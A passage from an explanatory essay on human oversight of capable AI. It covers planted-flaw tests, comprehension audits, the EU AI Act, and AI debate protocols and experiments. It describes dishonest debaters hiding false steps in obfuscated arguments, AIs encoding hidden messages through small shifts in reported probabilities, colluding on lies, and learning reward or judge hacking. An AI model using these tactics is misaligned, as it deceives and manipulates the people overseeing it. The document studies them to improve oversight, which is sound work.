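Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the officials catch 16 of 20 planted flaws, their true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. They may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the result would probably overstate how well they usually do. The testers must keep a reliable record of every flaw they plant, or one could end up in a real pipe.

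A harder problem is that testers can only plant flaws they know how to make. They can count a river's flow twice or leave a village out of the demand forecast, but they can't plant an error that a far more capable AI might make in year thirty and that no person would recognise. A good score would show that the officials catch familiar mistakes, which is a reason to trust their review of the first three years but a weak reason to trust their review of later years.

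Planted flaws also wouldn't reveal the influence that Herdagdelen and colleagues measured, because neither of the two options was defective. The region could detect it by repeating their experiment on its own staff, giving different groups of officials copies of the AI that argue for different defensible options and counting how often each group follows its copy. The officials would have to agree to such tests in advance, without knowing which decisions the tests would cover. If nearly everyone followed the AI on questions such as how to weigh farms against households, the region should get people's views on those questions before the AI gives its own.

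### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct check, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick a substantial piece of work, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. Those people couldn't use AI during the questioning. If they didn't show enough understanding, they would have to stop developing the work and any release that depends on it until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

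No single person has to understand everything, as long as someone responsible understands each key part. The depth of understanding required varies by subject. Contributors need a thorough grasp of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them. They only need to know what is generally known in the industry about the AI model's inner workings, since nobody can yet fully explain why a model behaves as it does.

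Bodkin and colleagues see signs that reviewers are already struggling with the volume of AI work. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while reviewers made fewer comments per line. Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to check it. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code than those who learned it without AI, and were not significantly faster on average.

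Audits might change behaviour even when nobody fails one. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An official who may have to explain a pricing formula to an auditor has a reason to work through it before approving it.

An audit could still miss deference to the AI. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment remembered most of their decisions and could defend them, often with the agent's own arguments, so many might have passed. An auditor could make the test harder by asking analysts to make the best case for the option they rejected, or to say what evidence would have changed their minds. Some could also answer those questions by repeating what the AI said, but they would at least have to know there was another option.

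In the water office, auditors could set a demanding standard for the plan's first three years, because the officials and their engineers should be able to explain why prices rise and what happens if a repair is late. If the auditors required a thorough understanding of the groundwater forecast for year thirty, nobody could pass, and the region could not use that part of the plan. They could instead accept that nobody understands the forecast, as Bodkin and colleagues do for the inner workings of AI models, but then the officials could pass without being able to judge the part of the plan where their judgment is most needed.

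### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

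Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The water office would not meet this requirement by appointing a junior clerk who can't read the forecasts and would lose her job for rejecting one.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The list includes AI used as a safety component in the water supply, so it could cover a system that controls pressure in the mains. It probably would not cover an AI that drafts a fifty-year plan or agents that help choose an AI company's next research project.

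Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand, as Bodkin and colleagues note. It covers what overseers are able to do, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. An overseer who understands automation bias and has a working stop button can still approve every proposal.

### When oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that requiring people to oversee these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that called for such oversight and concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They don't reliably notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

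Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt. A government can answer concerns about a system by saying that a person makes the final decision, but if that person can't catch the errors, the public is reassured without being protected. Blame also shifts from the people who built or bought the system to the employee who makes the final decision. In the water office, the official who signed the plan might be blamed for an aquifer failure she couldn't have predicted.

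He would therefore require an agency to show why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision at all before using it, and to provide evidence that the agency's planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This would put the burden on the agency instead of on an employee who must find the system's mistakes one at a time.

One reply is that Green's evidence counts more against badly designed review than against review itself. An overseer who has two minutes per case, no independent information and a manager who dislikes delays will probably approve almost everything. She might do much better with fewer cases, real accountability and regular tests with planted flaws. Airport screening and clinical laboratories show that organisations can measure how well people check, and the experiment by Mosier and colleagues suggests that accountability can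 make them check better. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency that could prove its reviewers were effective would have the evidence he asks for.

The water officials might be able to provide that evidence for the first three years of the plan. They could plant flaws in the repair schedule, count how many they caught and publish the result. For year thirty, they couldn't show that anyone can tell a good forecast from a bad one. Under Green's rule, the region would have to leave that part of the plan out or find oversight that works better than having officials read and sign the proposal.

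## How debate between AIs is meant to help a human judge

The water officials can't tell a good forecast for year thirty from a bad one, but a second AI might be able to, and it could show them where the first AI went wrong. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner.

### From a question to one disputed point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other one. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most useful true things. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. Each AI chooses its own answer, and both may give the same one if they expect it to be the easiest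 to defend.

Suppose the officials ask how much water the region's pipes lose each day. The network has 1,048,576 sections, and an engineer can measure the leak in any one of them in an afternoon. The first AI answers 40 million litres, and the second says this is too low. The first must then give a figure for each half of the network, and the two must add up to 40 million. If the total is too low, the figure for at least one half must be too low, and the second AI picks one it says is too low. The first AI then splits that half the same way. After twenty splits they disagree about a single section of pipe, and an engineer measures it. The first AI wins if its figure for that section is right.

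Twenty two-way choices give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible end points, but the judge follows only one path of twenty claims. She does a small addition at each step and needs one measurement at the end. She can learn about the whole network from this path because the second AI chose it to expose an error. If a capable critic can't find a bad figure, there probably isn't one, whereas a path chosen at random would almost always miss a single bad figure.

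Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the pipe debate, a liar has to keep defending a false figure until the dispute is about one pipe that anyone can measure. The researchers say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. The two AIs also need to be about equally strong, which developers can arrange by having a model debate a copy of itself.

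### What a weak judge could decide in theory

To find out how hard a question debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI gives it evidence to check, it can confirm the "yes" answers to NP problems, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. If a second AI may reply, it can settle whether there is some proposal x that survives every possible objection y:

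∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need an exponential amount of time.

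PSPACE includes the question of who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but she can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, though most computer scientists believe it is.

The result assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a debate may depend on concepts the judge has never met. In one of their examples, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long ends in a single inference about "forgetful functors". A judge who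 doesn't know what these are might still check the logic, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably.

### An argument with one hidden false step

In the pipe debate, the second AI knew which half was wrong. Now suppose the two AIs disagree about whether the groundwater will last for fifty years. The first argues in 10,000 steps that it will. The second has learned from thousands of other aquifers that this one will run dry. Only one of the steps is false, and neither AI knows which, so the second can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the false one. An argument with 10,000 true steps would look almost the same to her, and a dishonest opponent could also insist that it contained a mistake.

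Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated-argument problem. They ran debates between people and found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. If her answer is wrong and she uses ten independent claims like this, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. She doesn't need to know which ones are false, so she has no secret for her opponent to uncover.

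A simpler illustration uses a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest AI could say that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. Its opponent would know that at least one of these claims was false but would have to find a factor to show which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because it assumes the honest AI has unlimited computing power.

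Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search or sturdy enough to survive a few errors. They believe no such argument exists for many important decisions. An expert's long experience may justify 90 percent confidence, even if the expert can't write down a case that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

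*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which one AI writes out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check. A second AI reads all the steps and names one as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Each side can also question copies of the other that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. The honest AI needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

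Another version of the method handles questions on which people's judgments vary. In one example, an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves out a study because it estimates that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other AI objects, human raters examine the study, and the first AI wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent. The total work required depends on K, a bound on how much small errors in these estimates can change the final result.

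A fixed number of human judgments can still be very large. With the published protocol's constants and K = 1, one objection would require roughly 20 million. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than a practical system would need, but they don't show that a practical number of judgments would be enough.

A more basic limit is that debate requires a solution that people could verify by reading the complete argument, given enough time. In the water office, debate could help with the 200,000 pages of model runs, which the officials could understand but don't have time to read. It couldn't help with a drought pattern that the AI uses but can't put into human terms.

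### Putting a probability on every step

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to deal with hidden flaws in an argument without writing out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover divides its claim into a few smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low and divides that claim in turn. This continues until a person can judge what remains. The prover earns points for finding errors in the estimates, with more points for larger errors.

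Suppose the prover divides "the groundwater will last" into ten claims that must all hold. One is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, because it is sure that one of the ten is false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so the prover gains little from a flaw it can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over many questions, the estimator can compete with the prover using comparable computing effort. This works only if each claim has few parts, since their bound on the effort grows at least eightfold with each added part.

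But an honest prover with ten true claims could face the same estimates, each again off by only ten points. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Formally, the argument must be ρ-stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the errors are related. An argument that needs all ten claims to hold has a ρ of 10, because a 10 percent chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

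The prover might instead cite 99 test wells and say that 66 of them show stable groundwater. At least 17 of those 66 reports would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is just under 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example in which two-thirds of published studies support a drug.

Without stability, the estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may lose with a true one. The officials would still avoid bad plans, but they would also reject some good ones. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

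### Why some arguments stay expensive to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first AI divides its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If the second AI shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, the first AI loses. Otherwise, the second AI picks a smaller claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that claim. The second AI doesn't have to know which claim is false.

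If 66 of 99 wells supposedly support the conclusion and the conclusion is false, a random choice among the 66 will find a false report at least a quarter of the time. If only 50 wells supposedly support it, a single false report is enough to overturn the majority, and a random choice may have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. The odds get worse each time the AIs have to divide the argument again before a person can judge it:

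| What the conclusion depends on | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie after one division | After three divisions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 wells in favour | just under 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Thirty links that must all hold | 30 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 27,000 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 wells in favour | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

The judge can improve these odds by repeating the debate. In the first case, the full argument has 970,299 claims at its lowest level, but about 300 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch a false conclusion 99 percent of the time. The thirty-link argument has 27,000 claims at its lowest level, and a debate may have only a 1 in 27,000 chance of reaching the false one, so the judge would do better to read all the claims. Much of the water plan depends on chains like this, such as the one from a price rise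 to cracked mains in year nineteen.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without access to how they reach them. They therefore call their protocol instance-optimal. To make the plan easier to check, the AI would have to find a sturdier argument for it, and there may not be one.

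Their protocol does have an advantage over the older prover-estimator debate for the water office. Its guarantee applies to every individual question, while prover-estimator debate's holds only on average. This matters because the region has just one fifty-year plan to get right.

### Judges who make mistakes

Most of this theory takes human judgments as the standard of what is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that must learn a judge's standard from her verdicts, some of which are wrong. It constructs cases in which the AIs would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but with k wrong verdicts the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, k wrong answers eventually lead to little more than k mistakes. The debate cases are worst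 cases, so a typical judge's errors may do less damage.

In other cases, AIs that argue against each other can't learn the judge's standard, while AIs that cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating AIs can choose arguments that help them find out what the judge cares about, even if those arguments wouldn't win. That would help in the water office, where the AIs don't fully know what the officials value. But Irving and colleagues warn that AIs rewarded for cooperating could agree on the same lies. The officials would then have no critic with a reason to expose those lies.

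It is also harder to decide how much checking is enough when the judge makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who questions a single large language model (LLM), accepts its claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Suppose each check catches a false claim a quarter of the time, and the person wrongly fails a true claim on 3 percent of checks. After 11 checks, the chance of being accepted is about 4 percent for a false claim and 72 percent for a true one. After 17 checks, those chances fall to less than 1 percent and about 60 percent. Dividing the review into smaller checks can help if the person makes fewer mistakes on each one. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations with AI models on both sides, so the study doesn't show how often people make such mistakes.

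The second AI may not always be necessary. For tasks with an exact mathematical definition, one AI can convince a weak checker of any true answer in PSPACE by responding to a series of challenges. This does not generally hold when the task depends on black-box human judgments, so doubly-efficient debate uses two competing AIs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient proofs by a single AI to some tasks that depend on such judgments.

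### Debating year thirty

Debate could help the officials most when a dispute about the plan can be narrowed to something they can check, such as a sum, a line of code or the record of a particular well. Even a disagreement about a fifty-year simulation can be narrowed this way. Fifty years are about 18,000 days, so halving the disputed period fifteen times would be enough to find a single day on which the two AIs disagree about what the simulation does. An engineer could then check that day's calculation.

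Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the simulation contains no randomness. Otherwise, a dishonest AI could choose rainfall that looks normal every day but makes the fifty years together far wetter than anyone should expect, and the officials would find no single day to object to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having both AIs contribute to each random number, so neither can choose the weather. But the first AI must again write out every step.

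None of this shows that the simulation describes the real aquifer. Irving and colleagues compare such a dispute to a debate about a coin toss whose result the judge never sees. The officials can't check a forecast of the groundwater in year thirty until that year comes. They can judge only which AI makes better use of the evidence available now, and both AIs may be wrong.

An AI could also argue that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues would instruct judges to reward an AI that admits ignorance, as long as it can defend this against an opponent that claims to know more. If one AI shows that forecasts for this aquifer are worthless after year fifteen, the officials would have a reason to avoid plans that depend on forecasts beyond that point, even though they still couldn't say what will happen to the groundwater.

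### When the dispute is about values

Suppose the two AIs agree that a plan would keep the river flowing in August and put forty smallholdings out of business. They can still debate how much water the farms use or how many jobs would be lost, and that debate may come down to records that the officials can check. But once the facts are settled, the AIs may still disagree about whether keeping the river flowing is worth losing the farms, which engineers can't determine by measurement.

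Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. Barnes and Christiano ask the judge which answer is better instead of which is true, so a debate about the farms could still produce a winner. The judge would then decide by her own values. Such a debate could improve her decision by raising consequences she had missed, such as the flooded cemetery. But the proofs assume that a question has a stable answer, or at least stable odds of each answer. When people weigh a river against farms, the order of the arguments may affect what they decide, and a long debate may change what they care about.

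Whoever chooses which two plans the AIs defend would also have agenda control, as the AI did when it set the order of the votes on the reservoir, underground storage and rationing.

Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could persuade people to give up moral views that were wrong from the start. They suggest testing this on questions where people's first answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. For the river and the farms, someone would first have to say which answer counts as biased, and people in the region may disagree about that.

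### Honest debaters who still steer the judge

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how an AI can influence a judge who still reaches the right verdict. In their example, an AI has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and several different sets of evidence would show it. If the AI's goals also include getting people to blame poor maintenance, it can choose the evidence that suggests poor maintenance. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but she also forms a view about who is responsible, which nobody debated. Kamenica and Gentzkow's adviser uses true evidence to win approval for the proposal at hand, whereas the AI here leaves the verdict correct and influences some other decision.

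Holland and colleagues analyse this effect in doubly-efficient debate. The AI slightly shifts each probability it reports, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. The shifts barely affect its chance of winning because they are small enough to pass as ordinary estimation error. Over many rounds, however, they can add up until the record reveals a substantial share of the hidden information.

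The opponent could partly remedy this by objecting to a pattern across many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. This gives the judge more work, and even smaller shifts would still go undetected. The analysis measures how much information the record contains, so it doesn't show that a human judge would notice the message or change her mind because of it.

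In the water office, two AIs might debate whether the groundwater is falling. The first argues that it is, using accurate examples that all come from farm wells. The second has no reason to mention the towns, because doing so wouldn't help it win. The officials correctly conclude that the groundwater is falling, but they may also come to blame the farmers, even if the towns pump just as much. That blame could influence them months later, when they have to decide whose supply to cut.

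Barnes and Christiano let debaters challenge the overall impression that a set of true claims creates. This could expose a misleading argument about whether the groundwater is falling, but wouldn't give either AI a reason to correct an impression about who is to blame.

### Is the judge an author of the goal?

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the first AI can be sure of winning only by naming the one she would like best, since otherwise its opponent could name a better one. Similarly, two well-trained AIs might propose a water plan that closely fits the officials' values before the officials have said anything. The officials' values would then affect the plan, which is one test of joint authorship.

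But the AIs learn very little about the officials' reasons from their choice of winner. An official may prefer a plan because it protects the river or because it costs less, and her vote looks the same either way. To take part as an author, she would need to be able to write the question, add her own plan and have both AIs change their proposals in response to what she says.

The officials might not be the judges. Irving and colleagues propose debate mainly as a training method, and after training the AI can give its answer without a debate. Even during training, models that predict people's verdicts could judge most of the debates. In doubly-efficient debate, the AIs keep debating after training, but no person takes part, and users accept the first AI's answer unless the second points out a flaw. The human verdicts behind the water plan could come from raters the developer hired years earlier,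 who had never heard of the region.

Debate also discourages the AIs from changing their answers. In the holiday example, an AI that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because it has failed to defend its first answer. This rule keeps the debate on a single line of argument, which makes it short enough to judge. In a planning meeting, however, people often settle on an option nobody had in mind at the start, such as the farmer's idea of storing winter water underground. An AI that dropped its reservoir plan for that idea would lose the debate.

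## What experiments with debate have found

Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Such an experiment needs debaters who know more than the judge, and researchers who know the right answer so they can score the judge's decision. Researchers can't use a real case in which an AI foresees more than anyone else, because nobody could do the scoring. They therefore use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage.

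Most experiments with debate compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer without an opponent. They usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

### Two ways to weaken a judge

In one kind of experiment, the judge answers a question about a short story that she can't read, while the debaters have read it and quote from it. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) uses pictures instead, and warns that an eloquent model can mislead the "blind" judge by describing things that aren't in the picture.

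The officials are in a similar position with the 200,000 pages of model runs. A debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting the right line, but neither AI can settle what the groundwater will do in year thirty that way, because there is no document to quote.

The other method uses a weaker language model as the judge. It sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is worse at working out whether the answer is right. Its difficulty is closer to that of the officials, who can't follow the reasoning. But the judge and the debaters have usually learned from similar data, so they probably share most of their concepts, and the experiment has nothing like a drought pattern that no human science has named. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* combines the two methods by hiding an adjustable amount of knowledge from a smaller judge model.

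Neither method reproduces delay. In both, the answer already exists when the debate begins, and a good enough debater can find it.

### The experiments before 2025

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate before human judges for one or two turns and found no significant benefit. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the text from the judges and found that debate between people beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text but used AI debaters, and found that debate helped weaker judges, more so when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and images as well as reading comprehension,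 with weaker models as judges.

| Study | Who argued, and before whom | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People before people | Stories, one or two turns | No significant gain from debate |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People before people | Hidden stories | Debate 84%, consultancy 74%, guessing 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | AI before people | Hidden stories | Debate 78%, consultancy 80%, guessing 50% |
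| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | AI before people and weaker AI | Hidden stories | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | AI before weaker AI | Many, often with nothing hidden | Debate usually beat consultancy but didn't reliably beat the unaided judge |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the judge can see the passage. Debate's advantage shrinks when she can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for a judge who couldn't read the text herself, rather than from helping her check an argument.

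The quality of the debaters mattered too. The AI debaters in the 2023 study used less than half as many quotations as human debaters did, and 35 percent of the text they quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3 percent in debates between people. The judges also varied a lot in accuracy. The best two judged a total of 36 human debates and were right in all of them.

Consultancy is also a rather artificial baseline for debate. In the 2023 study, dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40 percent of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74 percent implies that judges were right about 88 percent of the time with honest ones. Much of debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the experimenters tell the consultant to lie. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one experiment had believed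 the consultant about 90 percent of the time, which would make almost any alternative look good. A follow-up with a better-calibrated judge still favoured debate.

One earlier finding supports keeping the comparison, though. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell as the consultants improved. An office that relies on a single AI adviser might therefore judge its advice less accurately after each upgrade.

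In proofs about debate, the judge often looks at only one step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that tried this with people. Judges who each saw a single step could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees. After both have argued their positions, a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer alone. This is a fairer form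 of consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it didn't choose.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 80 percent, but its macro-F1 is 0.44 because it never identifies an incorrect answer. In the table, a gain of 14 points means a rise of 0.14.

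| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judges that checked the answer themselves: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
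| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a reviewed sample of cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once there was a critic, and tended to summarise what it had said. The gpt-oss judge was able to check answers, and did so in 82 percent of the reviewed consultancy cases, but it mostly stopped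 when it had a critic's response to read.

In the water office, a far more capable AI would easily meet the condition about the critic. The officials could meet the other condition for a sum or a well record, but not for a claim about year thirty, where they could only report that the two AIs disagreed. The experiment doesn't show how much debate would help when only the first condition is met, because in all five pairings the conditions were either both met or both unmet.

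Further tests narrowed down the source of the benefit. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. On the programming problems, a second consultant that also defended its own answer did not help as much as a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, its score under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while its score under debate barely changed, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the advantage to 7.3 points. Debate therefore helped most when the judge was weak, which is encouraging for people who expect to judge AIs more capable than themselves.

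But judges that saw a helpful critic scored within three points of the critic itself, which is good if the critic is honest. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong discussion of the work, objected that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", since the critic has no reason to attack a correct answer. The researchers agreed that their version isn't adversarial. The experiment shows that a good second opinion can help a weak judge, but it didn't test a second AI that was trying to win.

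### Human judges and contested facts

Two recent studies used human judges and AI debaters. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already held strong beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy and caused fewer people to abandon a correct belief. The benefit was largest, at 15.2 percent, for people with mainstream views. After debate, the human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

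In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people about ten subjects in science and technology that few of them knew well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three short turns each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

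An accuracy of 57.6 percent is a real improvement for people who started out below chance, but it isn't far above chance. Officials who chose between two plans with that accuracy would pick the worse one about two times in five. The debates were short, with at most 100 words a turn, so longer ones might have produced better results.

People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy here than in the experiments on AI advice. When people rated their confidence in a judgment at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, they were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall. They were that confident in only about 28 percent of their judgments. The officials could act on those and look for more evidence about the rest.

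Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When groups voted after a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the group's choice was right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. The officials might do better to record their votes before they meet.

The language models that Carro and colleagues used as judges gained much less. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop might be due to chance. Models scored higher than people in the COVID-19 study, but the two results are compatible because a judge can start out knowing more answers and still gain nothing from a debate.

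The researchers also tested panels of three judges in which they gave one judge a different starting belief from the other two. In panels of identical models, the lone judge switched to the majority's view more often when it was right (25.8 percent of the time) than when it was wrong (17.7 percent). In panels made up of different models, it switched more often when it was wrong. These results are a problem for the plan to let models that predict people's verdicts judge most debates during training, because people and models may react differently to the same debate.

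### Training models to win debates

A model that trains against a fixed judge for long enough may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. A critic might prevent it by pointing out the judge's mistakes.

The first results from training models to debate were mixed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael showed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate, but again on stories that the judge couldn't read. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether training also improves the answers. Gould and colleagues approximated training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic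 added little. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells and colleagues trained models directly, on mathematics. The answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

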